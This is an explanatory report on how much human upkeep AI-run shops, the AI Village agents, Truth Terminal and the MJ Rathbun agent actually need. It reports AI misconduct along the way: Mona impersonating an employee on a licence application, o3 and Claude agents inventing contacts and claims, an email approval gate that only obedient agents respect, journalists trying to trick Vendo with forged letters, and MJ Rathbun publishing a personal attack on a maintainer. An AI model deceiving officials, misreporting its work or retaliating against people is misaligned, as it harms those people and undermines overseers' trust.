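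In the first week of stock orders, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of both orders. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

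The baristas' warning that eggs explode barely counts as upkeep, since they would have told a human manager the same thing. But a human manager would have walked into the kitchen and seen that there was no stove. Some of Mona's apparent poor judgement may come from never having seen the place, and a camera or a better equipment list might help with that more than a cleverer model.

Mona made a more serious mistake when it applied for an alcohol licence. It pretended to be an Andon Labs employee because it believed officials would give a human priority. Observer doesn't mention whether anyone corrected the application.

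### "Zero human decision-makers"

Petersson told USA Today that Andon Labs had to sign the lease on Luna's shop but that otherwise "she has full autonomy". Moneywise repeats the quotation but adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. The shop's website called it San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and quoted "Luna, Owner", but Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs owns the shop outright.

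Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Fortune, 2026) makes the boldest claim, describing the original machine as running with no human input. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson "frames it as zero human 'decision-makers'", then explains that people still do the physical work and that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two full-time workers. These details mostly correct the article's opening. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) uses the more careful phrase "minimal human intervention".

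Petersson's phrase is fair if it means that nobody has the job of manager. The reporting supports that claim, since no one at Andon Labs seems to choose the candles or set the price of a coffee. But there was a lot of other work to do, as the table shows.

| Matter | What the agents did | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Luna commissioned a mural, and Mona arranged the utilities | Andon Labs signed both leases | Stan, Landymore, Petersson |
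| Permits | Mona applied for food and outdoor-seating permits | Andon Labs obtained the shop's permits | Business Today, Landymore, bzh.life |
| Staff | Both agents hired staff, and Luna recommended a dismissal | Andon Labs employs the shop's staff, and it reviewed and carried out the dismissal | Observer, Stan |
| Stock and prices | Both agents chose products and set prices | Andon Labs approves the shop's significant purchases | Stan, Business Today, Moneywise |
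| Physical work | None | Attendants restock the shop, and baristas prepare the food and drink | Axios, Landymore |
| Software | Luna reported a broken checkout tool | "The Board" dealt with faults and requests for new features | Andon Market |

Several of the entries under "What people did" are decisions. Petersson said his team would have stepped in if Luna had made a wrong or unethical choice about the late employee. Someone who can refuse a dismissal and lets it go ahead has made a decision, even if the agent proposed the dismissal. The phrase also leaves out the people who choose the model, write the instructions and supply the money.

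He also told Fortune that six months after the first machine went in, it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". That was about the end of 2025, when Anthropic was reporting that the agents still needed a lot of human support and the *Journal*'s machine had just gone bankrupt. The Fortune article also credits the agents with passing a Swedish labour inspection, but doesn't say what the inspectors looked at or who dealt with them.

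Petersson acknowledged in the same interview that agents do best in simple businesses and that shops and cafés are messier. Backlund complains that people who look only at the failures miss how capable the agents are. Mona's dealings with utilities and wholesalers are a good example of that capability.

### Did the agents need less help by late 2026?

These shops clearly need more physical labour than Claudius did. Claudius needed someone to fill a fridge now and then, whereas Luna's shop and Mona's café need attendants and baristas throughout opening hours. A better language model won't reduce this work, because it can't do physical tasks.

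Andon Labs seems to have loosened its approval requirements. In December 2025, Claudius had to check with a human before any purchase. A few months later, Luna had a card and needed approval only for significant purchases. Andon Labs may have done this because the agents had become more reliable, but a company that wants to study autonomy has other reasons to relax its rules.

Better models are most likely to reduce the need for rescue and steering, but the evidence is mixed. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, while Claudius had accepted forged board minutes six months earlier. The two attacks were different, though. Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before the conference. Forgetting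 was behind the problems with Mona's gloves and Luna's handbook too, so it remained a common reason for people to step in during 2026.

The café's later history shows why a drop in interventions would be hard to interpret. During the summer, Mona noticed that pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food. By November the only food on offer was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and lunchtime customers were walking out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model by then, but the display case was still empty. Apparently nobody had overruled the decision. A log of the café would show few interventions over food because the operator put up with the result.

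No one has published the hours that people spent on any of these businesses. Even with those figures, an office fridge and a café with a kitchen would be hard to compare. The best test would be to run the same café under an old and a new model, with people stepping in under the same rules each time. The existing café has had one location and changed models along the way, although Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* relays a description of it as a "controlled experiment".

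Both businesses outlasted their first months, but their earnings did not cover their costs. Andon Market was still open in mid-August, when a Pirate Wires reporter visited and an employee called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a boss. In the spring, Luna had put the shop's monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a gap of at least $6,300. Rent alone will total $270,000 over the three-year lease, nearly three times Luna's starting budget. Backlund hopes to keep Luna running that whole time.

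The café was still open in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the day's takings. Somebody else therefore has to pay for rent, wages and coffee.

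## How often do people step in at the AI Village?

The agents in the AI Village work entirely on computers, so they don't need people to stock shelves or make coffee. In June 2026 the project's founder, Binksmith, estimated that its staff sent the agents one message to start each week's goal and "maybe 1-4 steering messages" after that. People had helped much more in the first months, when any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. The estimate covers only chat messages, and people also do a good deal for the agents outside the chat.

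### What the staff supply

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run the Village since 1 April 2025. In *Season 1 Recap*, staff member Tekofsky writes that the idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*.

Binksmith explained in *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that each agent has its own Linux virtual machine, which the project rents from a hosting company. Staff also set up Google Workspace and GitHub accounts for each agent and supply a credential that lets the agents publish websites. Many sites accept a Google login, and some agents have used theirs to join Substack, Twitter and the T-shirt printer Printful.

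Some sites also require proof that the customer is human. When the agents had to open online shops in June 2025, Binksmith gave them his own details for these checks, according to *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which the agent Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and AI Digest's staff corrected. Accounts can also stop working later. In June 2026 GitHub banned some of the agents, and staff told them that a solution was in progress.

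Staff choose most of the goals. They usually announce a new one in the chat on Monday and add a reminder to every agent's prompt. Occasionally, they let the agents choose for themselves.

Staff give some models extra help. They remind the Gemini agents to look up a button's exact position before clicking on it, and never to click and type in the same step, because the agents kept making these mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so staff set up a script that lets it use Gmail through typed commands.

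Staff also remove agents, though rarely. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that they retired Grok 4 because it could not work out how to call tools, and OpenAI's o3 because it had spent months spreading false information. o3 once invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours. Retiring such an agent makes the group look more capable and probably saves staff some steering messages, even though none of the remaining agents has improved.

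The Village runs only on weekdays and is switched off at night. It ran for two hours a day at first, three from 18 July 2025, four from 22 October, and eight by July 2026. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that the agent joined in April 2025 and had 2,038 active hours by November 2026. That is about 85 days of round-the-clock running, spread over 19 months. The schedule leaves staff at least 16 hours between sessions to fix things. If a computer breaks at the end of Friday's session, someone can fix it over the weekend and the agent will lose no working time.

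### From an open chat to a closed one

For the first few months, the agents shared their chat with whoever was watching. Some viewers were helpful. Several agents kept typing an email's subject line into the box for the recipient's address, and AI Digest's summary of the first goal mentions countless attempts by frustrated humans to put them right. (Claude models write these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

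Other viewers gave the agents side tasks. One got o1 to play Wordle on the first day of a charity fundraiser, and another had the agents write maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter. A few viewers trolled the agents. While the agents were designing merchandise, a user called BearSquirrel announced that squirrel-related stocks had fallen and Japanese bears were up, and Gemini abandoned its design of a flowering neural network to draw a bear.

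Binksmith also steered the agents in the chat. He noticed that they were writing long Google Docs and struggling to share them, so he suggested that they type the text into the chat instead. The agents agreed to ban Google Docs, but then started writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the other agents couldn't read them.

Staff closed the chat to viewers because they wanted to see what strategies the agents would come up with by themselves. Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky writes that it closed midway through the merchandise goal, which ran from 26 June to mid-July. The earlier closing date is better supported, since a visitor who tried to help Gemini on 10 July needed a workaround to write in the chat. Staff may have reopened it for a while in August, between goals.

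The table shows how the set-up changed.

| Period | Agents | Hours each weekday | Who could write in the chat | What staff reported doing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Agents, staff and viewers | Setting goals and giving advice | Tekofsky, The Cognitive Revolution |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Agents and staff | Setting goals, and stepping in when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they could not overcome | Tekofsky |
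| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Agents and staff | Adding rules after agents spammed people and made false claims | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | Agents and staff | A kickoff message and perhaps 1–4 steering messages a week | Binksmith |
| July 2026 onwards | Up to 27 | 8 | Agents and staff | No new estimate | AI Village, Kozobarich |

The estimate of 1–4 messages applies to a 20-hour week. A later copy of Binksmith's FAQ, on the AI Village newsletter, lists new hours of 9am to 5pm, or 40 hours a week, but its passage about steering still refers to 20 hours. It is therefore unclear whether staff now send more messages per week, fewer, or the same number.

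### What the estimate covers

Binksmith writes that staff "strongly avoid intervening" because they want to see how the agents act on their own. He gives these exceptions:

- They send a message if they have to pause the Village to fix a fault in the scaffold.
- They sometimes explain a tool or some other part of the set-up when the agents are understandably confused, for example because staff forgot to mention it in the prompt.
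- They sometimes redirect agents that have drifted far from the goal, especially if the agents seem to have misread it.

In the last case, the staff often leave the agents alone to see how far they will drift, so the number of steering messages depends on the staff's patience as well as the agents' competence. During a gaming contest in August 2025, o3 spent the whole week looking for a spreadsheet, according to the AI-written summary on AI Digest's timeline. In October, the agents spent the last day of a project to reduce global poverty trying to correct a two-space indentation error, and missed their deadline. An engineer could have fixed it in about a minute. A business that depended on these agents would presumably have sent them more messages.

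Some weeks required more than the usual handful of interventions. In September 2025, the agents were supposed to hold debates but became absorbed in documenting bugs. According to the summary, Binksmith repeatedly told them to get back to debating. The agents later found that they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs.

Steering messages don't always work. Kozobarich, who observed the Village as an outsider, describes two cases in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In the first, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it did not exist, they took this for gaslighting. In the second, the agents were playing a game with secret saboteurs and voted out a player whose software had failed. A staff member explained the next day that the fault had been real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one noted in its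 memory that the player had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Software now does some of the steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often promised to make progress and then stopped early, once by 80 minutes. Kozobarich reports that the Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents, and that only repeated nudges got Sonnet working again. Binksmith's estimate doesn't include these nudges because no person sends them, though a person had to notice the problem and write the software.

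Outsiders also help the agents. The agents have public email addresses, and people sometimes email them suggestions. Binksmith says this is infrequent and the agents often ignore their email. But one viewer was a great help in the 2026 fundraiser, and by the autumn Gemini was listing a human artist called Nervli among its collaborators, as a "technical spotter".

Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* said the models run autonomously, with researchers providing only tasks and goals. The organisers would like the Village to work roughly this way, but Tekofsky calls the agents "semi-autonomous". The article omits the accounts, special instructions, repairs and mid-goal messages that people provide, most of which AI Digest discloses.

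### Asking permission to contact people

By June 2026 the agents had to ask staff before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans. An agent submits the recipient and the text through a tool, and a person approves or refuses. Staff approve a message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need permission to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

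The rule followed an autumn in which the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their poverty project and a word game. Most of the emails contained made-up claims, but only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented many of the addresses. Kozobarich traces one of the claims to a polite and probably automatic rejection from the charity Heifer International. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their benefits screener was useful, and soon told others that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

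In December, staff asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and the agents decided to send thank-you emails to strangers. Willison reports that one recipient, the programmer Rob Pike, was furious. Staff then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. The approval tool was introduced in mid-April 2026.

The approval gate is mainly oversight, since its purpose is to protect the people who get the emails. The agents have working email accounts, and Binksmith says that when staff refuse a request, the scaffold prompts the agent not to go ahead. He doesn't mention anything that would block the email if the agent sent it anyway, so the gate may stop only agents that obey the prompt.

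Approvals probably take more staff attention than steering. More than 15 agents can submit requests, and somebody has to read each one and judge its value to a stranger. AI Digest hasn't said how many requests come in or how many it refuses.

### Results with and without human chat

While the chat was open to viewers, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco to hear a story the agents had written. After it closed, they recruited 39 people for a study and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. They also sold about $200 of merchandise in a competition that started before the chat closed and ended afterward. Tekofsky describes these later achievements as almost fully autonomous.

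| Goal | Chat | Result | Known human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, April–May 2025 | Open | $1,984 | Viewers advised the agents and were the main donors | AI Digest, Tekofsky |
| Story event, May–June 2025 | Open | 23 people came | A volunteer led the event | The Cognitive Revolution |
| Merchandise, June–July 2025 | Open, then closed | About $200 in sales | Binksmith lent his details, and staff repaired Gemini's computer | Tekofsky, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* |
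| Study of human subjects, September 2025 | Closed | 39 participants | Staff stopped the agents from misleading participants | Tekofsky |
| Newsletters, late 2025 | Closed | 98 subscribers for the most popular | No specific help described | Tekofsky |

These figures don't measure the value of the chat, because the goals were all different and dollars given to charity can't sensibly be compared with newsletter subscribers. The Village also changed over time. By the end of 2025 it had more agents, used better models and ran for at least twice as many hours a day.

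Some of the results are also less impressive than they sound. The agents had hoped for 100 people at their event. Their study needed 126 participants, and it couldn't have answered its question even with all 126 because the agents forgot to include a control condition.

What people had said in the chat still had effects after it closed. Gemini went on to sell four items with the Japanese bear design it had adopted on a troll's advice.

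The same viewers remained as an audience, and Tekofsky notes that they were often the agents' readers and customers. Someone who has watched an AI struggle for two weeks to open a shop may buy a T-shirt out of affection. That purchase is not upkeep, but an agent with no audience would have to find customers who simply want the shirt.

The later results show that, without coaching in the chat, the agents could recruit strangers and publish things people wanted to read. In spring 2025 they had struggled to send an email. Better models probably explain most of this change, since closing the chat left the agents with less help.

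### The second fundraiser

In April 2026, on the Village's first anniversary, staff asked some of its newest agents to choose a charity and raise money again. The agents were much more capable than those of 2025, but they raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to fewer people being excited to follow along, since followers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She thinks interest fell partly because the chat was closed, so viewers could no longer join in and help, and partly because AI agents had lost their novelty.

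If the chat had been the only difference, the $1,474 shortfall would be an estimate of what the viewers' participation was worth. Even then, viewers in 2025 both advised the agents and gave them money, so some of the shortfall could come from lost donations rather than worse work by the agents.

But a lot else had changed. In 2025 the agents could write to anyone, whereas in 2026 they had rules against contacting strangers, and an AI-written summary describes the approvals as slow. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which didn't require approval, but those agents had no money. Tekofsky thinks they were continuing from the previous week, which they had spent talking to agents outside the Village. They also built 29 campaign pages, two games and a YouTube channel, so lack of effort was not the problem.

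People helped with the second fundraiser too. For much of the campaign, the agents believed that the total to beat was $232. On the thirteenth day, Binksmith told them that it was $1,984, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). He also introduced the new approval tool, which lost all of that day's requests. Tekofsky fixed it the next day and urged the agents to do something more creative than posting links.

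A viewer known as Minuteandone did even more. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone then found cut-off links in the video descriptions, objected that the campaign's thank-you letters were misleading, and suggested that the agents build a game. The AI-written summary compares this to a one-person quality assurance department. Most of these interventions would count as steering, though Minuteandone wasn't on the staff.

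AI Digest reports that the agents raised $510 from 17 donors, while a copy of the campaign's donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $1,050 from 15 supporters. Some money may have arrived after the goal ended. By either figure, the agents raised much less than in 2025.

Tekofsky warns that the Village is a field experiment and can't isolate differences like these. A cleaner test would be to run two copies of it at the same time, with the same models and rules, and let viewers write in only one. This would work better for a goal like building a website than for a fundraiser, where the two groups would compete for the same donors. Such a test seems feasible, since AI Digest has already rerun some goals with changes, such as a gaming contest in which the agents couldn't share information.

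### Two repairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro has twice become so convinced that something was wrong with its computer that staff decided to do something about it.

People first stepped in during the merchandise goal. Gemini spent two weeks struggling with what it thought were bugs and concluded that it was trapped. The problems were mostly caused by Gemini clicking in the wrong places, although its terminal, the window for typed commands, did have a real fault at one point. Gemini emailed the staff's helpdesk but ignored the reply. On 9 July 2025 it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" online.

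The next day a staff member called Zak and a visitor, Larissa Schiavo, joined the closed chat to talk to Gemini. Carrigan quotes Schiavo's account in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*. Gemini kept leaving to check its email, and Zak had to remind it to come back. Schiavo told it there were "two humans in the chat who would like to help you". Zak explained that Gemini was misclicking because it wasn't properly using the tool that finds a button's position. Its computer was also fully restarted.

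Gemini ended the competition with $22 in profit. It's hard to say how much the repair contributed, because the accounts differ. By Gemini's own account, it had only a day left when help arrived and then rushed to list its T-shirt. According to the staff's corrections, the upload came five days before the end, which would be within about a day of the repair, and Gemini's shop had already been open for about a week. According to the AI-written timeline, Gemini never listed a product.

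By June 2026 Gemini had a new theory, that an adversary was working against it through its computer, and had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with what it considered irrefutable proof. This time staff asked the other agents to help. On 22 June, Tekofsky told them all to move to one chatroom and gave them a link to control Gemini's computer remotely (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026).

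AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that other agents took nine minutes to persuade Gemini to drop its theory about an adversary. Gemini had announced that it would dismantle its firewall. Several agents begged it not to, one told it that the adversary was imaginary, and another suggested that it play a game instead. They then got it to test whether it could download a web page and install software. Both tests worked, and Gemini retracted the theory.

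They spent the rest of the four-hour session helping it install publishing software. This went less smoothly because several agents were typing into the same terminal at once. One of them eventually proposed that only one designated agent keep typing.

A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory. Gemini had gone back to working on the goals it was given, but it was no better at them. It now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an adversary, though most still came from its own misclicks. The restart and the conversations had changed the state of Gemini's computer and what Gemini believed about it, but they hadn't made the model any better at clicking.

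The improvement may not have lasted either. Gemini soon returned to its suspicions, according to its AI-written profile from November 2026. By then it also relied on Claude Opus 4.8 for everyday help. When Gemini's terminal was broken, it pasted chapters of its novels into the chat, and Claude typeset them, corrected the numbering and published them. Sometimes Claude read the chapters directly from Gemini's screen.

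People did much less of the talking in the second repair, but staff organised it. They noticed the problem, set up the remote access, and cancelled everyone else's work for the day. The weekly estimate can miss this kind of intervention. Helping Gemini was that week's official goal, so the message that started the repair was a kickoff message, which a count of steering messages would leave out.

### What the transcripts could show

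A much better count should be possible from the Village's records, which AI Digest has put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Researchers can apply for access. The *AI Village dataset* contains about 123,000 chat messages from agents and people, 233,000 entries in a timeline of events, and 1.14 million steps of computer use.

A researcher could collect every message humans sent after the chat closed, then set aside the kickoff messages using the list of goals and their start times. At the rate Binksmith gives, there would be about 50 to 200 steering messages a year, few enough to read and sort by hand. The earlier messages would take longer to sort, because someone would have to decide whether each viewer was helping, chatting or making trouble.

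The dataset also has a dated log of changes to the prompts, tools, memory system and line-up of agents. Researchers could use it to count redesigns and to check whether an agent that suddenly improved had just received a new tool. Apparently neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic has released anything like it for Project Vend.

Counting restarts and repairs would be harder. The timeline includes "PAUSE" events, but some of these probably record an agent's own decision rather than staff stopping the Village to fix something, since GPT-4o used to pause itself for longer and longer periods. The AI-written summaries can't replace the transcripts, because the models that wrote them couldn't see what happened on the agents' computers. Agents' own reports are also unreliable, as Gemini's account of its T-shirt shop shows.

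AI Digest doesn't give a total for human interventions, and no outside researcher seems to have published one. AI Digest has counted how often the agents give each other instructions. Gemini's profile lists 450 requests from other agents, and says Gemini agreed to 96% and followed through on 88%. A similar table for requests from humans would answer much of the question.

A count based on the published files would still miss some of the work. AI Digest left its internal operational tables out of the release, and the published files don't include staff hours. If someone restarted a computer from the server side before the agents started on Monday, the transcript might show only a normal start to the day.

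## Who was operating the always-on social media agents?

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, created and ran Truth Terminal, an X account that some people consider the first AI millionaire. A language model drafted its posts, and Ayrey chose which ones to publish. An anonymous person operated MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, and claims to have sent it little more than short replies.

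The evidence is thinner than for the AI Village. For Truth Terminal, it is mostly Ayrey's remarks to interviewers. For MJ Rathbun, it is a log of the agent's public activity and the operator's account, most of which nobody can check.

### Where Truth Terminal's voice came from

In 2024, Ayrey set up two copies of Claude 3 Opus to talk to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models made up a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web.

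Ayrey then wanted a model of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. He further trained Llama, an openly available model from Meta, on about 500 megabytes of data, much of it from his own chats with Claude. Blake Dodge reports in *Slop World* that a mistake in Ayrey's code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests, such as one for goatse memes. The result was a crude, attention-seeking version of Ayrey, and he gave it an account on X in the summer of 2024.

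Training a model before a run isn't upkeep, but it affects how one reads the posts. Ayrey had instilled the model's obsession with the goatse meme through its training data, partly by accident, though a popular account called AISafetyMemes told its readers that an AI had discovered the meme and become obsessed with it.

The model could reply to people on X only if their posts were in its prompt, so strangers could influence the account by writing to it. The account once tweeted about a cryptocurrency after someone threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the account's exchanges about crypto, which counts as a redesign.

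### Did Ayrey select, edit or approve?

Ayrey described his part most clearly in an interview with Zarinah Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, where he said of the bot, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions".

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different continuations, or branches. A person can control the direction of the text by repeatedly reading several branches, picking the most interesting one and asking the model to continue from there. Ayrey called this navigating "into branches of novelty".

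This is much more than approving finished posts. Ayrey didn't tell Agnew how many branches he usually looks at, or whether every post goes through the process.

His other statements are hard to reconcile. In July 2024 he said the bot's tweets were "its own" but that he filtered its responses before posting them, checking for "isms and infohazards" (quoted in International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*). By that account, posts needed his approval. In October, as Ettinger reported in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, he said he had the account's log-ins but didn't post to it, and that he had deleted just two posts, both containing the goatse image. He also said he was monitoring the bot in real time to reinforce its learning. If he was deleting posts after they appeared, some may have gone out unchecked.

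Later the same month, users of X added a note to a post about the account, saying that the bot wrote its own content and that its human creator curated and posted it (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). The note cites three web pages, none of them first-hand, so it adds little to what Ayrey had said.

Perhaps Ayrey meant in October that he never posted anything he had written himself. The statements would then fit a single account, in which the model wrote the posts, Ayrey picked and published them, and he twice changed his mind. Or the software may have posted automatically for a while, while Ayrey only watched. According to IQ.wiki (2024), Ayrey intended to publish a research paper and an artist's statement explaining how the project worked, which suggests he knew people were confused.

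In 2025, he was still holding back some posts. He told *Slop World* that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

So Ayrey selected drafts and refused some. None of these statements describes him rewriting the model's sentences, although finding "the salient parts" could include cutting. Someone promoting an AI character has a reason to make it look independent, so his admissions that he selected and filtered drafts are fairly credible, while his claim that he didn't post deserves more caution.

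Selection can make an agent look much better. Suppose one draft in ten is funny. If Ayrey looked at ten drafts for each post and picked a funny one whenever he could, about 65% of the posts would be funny (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65), compared with 10% if he published every draft from the same model. These numbers are invented, but without the real ones nobody can judge the model from the account's posts.

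Checking a draft for racism is oversight, but choosing the most novel of several harmless drafts is closer to steering, since it keeps the account interesting.

Ayrey wasn't sure what the agent was. He suggested to Agnew that it might be the model, which had persuaded him to act on its behalf, or the ideas in its posts, which had persuaded other people to create cryptocurrencies. If a person chose and published every post, Truth Terminal barely counts as an agent in the sense used here, because the model wasn't carrying out its own actions. It also couldn't have been more active than Ayrey was.

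### Who held the million?

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered Truth Terminal a grant after a public exchange in which the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". He sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. Ettinger writes that the bitcoin went to the bot "or to Ayrey", because it was unclear whether the bot had any control over the wallet. Whoever controlled it moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

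In October 2024, people supposedly unconnected with Ayrey created a joke cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), inspired by the bot's posts. Holders of the coin tweeted at the bot's account, and the price jumped when the account posted about it. Many holders sent the account some of their coins as thanks.

AISafetyMemes then claimed that the AI had created a cryptocurrency worth $150 million, and some readers thought the AI owned that much. When Ettinger checked, the total supply of GOAT was worth more than $250 million, but Truth Terminal's wallet held just under $500,000, or about 0.2% of that. The bot's coins were later worth over a million dollars.

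The Information reported that Truth Terminal hyped the coin without being prompted by Ayrey. That may well be true, but the coin's holders had been prompting the bot by tweeting at it, and Ayrey may have picked the post. The bot's wallet was on its way to holding a million dollars, and Ayrey was still planning to add software that would let the bot see the balance.

A hacker broke into Ayrey's accounts during the craze and gambled away money in online casinos. In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation so that the AI could enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a weaker source, describes what is presumably the same organisation, a non-profit called the Truth Collective that was set up in early 2025 to hold the bot's wallets. Although an organisation now formally held the money, people still had to sign for it.

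*Slop World* describes Ayrey's filter and the tweets he held back, yet it also says that Truth Terminal had reached a certain level of success "all on its own". Ayrey disclosed much of his role, but summaries like this one left it out.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun's operator was much harder to find. The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to offer improvements to other people's software. In February 2026 it sent a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was answering a request labelled "Good first issue", which projects normally use for tasks suited to newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice.

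Nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and asked the owner to prove it by posting a key of their own on one of the agent's accounts. He thought an operator might need to check, which suggests that people can run these agents without watching them closely.

Shambaugh also asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour. Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh collected a more complete set of data, which he published on his blog, The Shamblog, with the post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours in.

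Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is at least good evidence that no one was typing each action, because a person would have had to stay awake for two and a half days and keep to a timetable. OpenClaw can act on a timer, through its heartbeat and scheduled jobs, so an ordinary installation would be expected to show regular activity.

The log can't show whether someone was sending the agent messages, because GitHub records only what an account does on GitHub. An operator who typed "hit back at him" into a chat window on another machine would leave no trace there. The log also doesn't show who wrote the instructions that the timer kept triggering. Shambaugh accepted this, writing that either someone had started the session with orders to retaliate or the behaviour had developed from harmless instructions as the agent edited its own goals.

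He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, hoping for clues about the operator. But much of the activity responded to other people, so he concluded that the plot probably reflected when American users were awake.

### What the operator says

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh quoted and assessed their account in a later post with the same main title, which the AI Incident Database republished (2026).

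According to the operator, MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. The operator told it to create scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects, submitting code and responding to comments. They also told it to write a blog so they could read about what it was doing without getting messages from it.

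The operator says their messages were mostly five to ten words long. Some were questions, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This is a strange steering message because it tells the agent to stop giving the operator the chance to approve or refuse its replies.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents most of this as the operator's claims. The table shows which of those claims have any other support.

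| What the operator claims | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent ran on OpenClaw | It had been identified as an OpenClaw agent before the operator came forward, and Willison noticed the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw on its profile |
| Scheduled jobs started most of its work | Regular activity day and night in the GitHub log |
| It had its own accounts | The GitHub account and the blog were public |
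| It ran on an isolated virtual machine | Operator's word only |
| It switched between several companies' models | Operator's word only |
| The published personality file is genuine | The agent posted a matching copy without the last few lines, but the operator could also post to that blog |
| The operator mostly sent very short replies | Operator's word only |
| The operator did not order the attack or read it beforehand | Operator's word, with some indirect support |
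| Corrective advice came only after the attack | The agent wrote the same in a confused comment |

The agent's comment is weak evidence. The agent said its operator had advised it to stop wasting tokens on arguments with maintainers, but it named that operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself.

The operator's denial, as Shambaugh quotes it, also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Given the lines around it, the operator almost certainly left out a "not", but much of their defence depends on this sentence.

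The operator's advice after the attack may matter more than the operator suggests. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours, which Shambaugh treats as a sign that nobody was using the agent to troll him. He doesn't say when the operator sent the message. If it came before the apology, the agent may have apologised because a person had told it to behave better, and it did not run unattended for the whole 59 hours.

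### Who wrote the personality file?

OpenClaw agents start each session by reading a file called SOUL.md, which describes their character in plain English. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people normally use to get a model to misbehave.

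Either a person or the agent may have written the combative lines. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to revise it as it learns who it is. In a statement quoted by a Hacker News commenter, the operator couldn't say which model had introduced or modified some of the lines, including "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator assumed that the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

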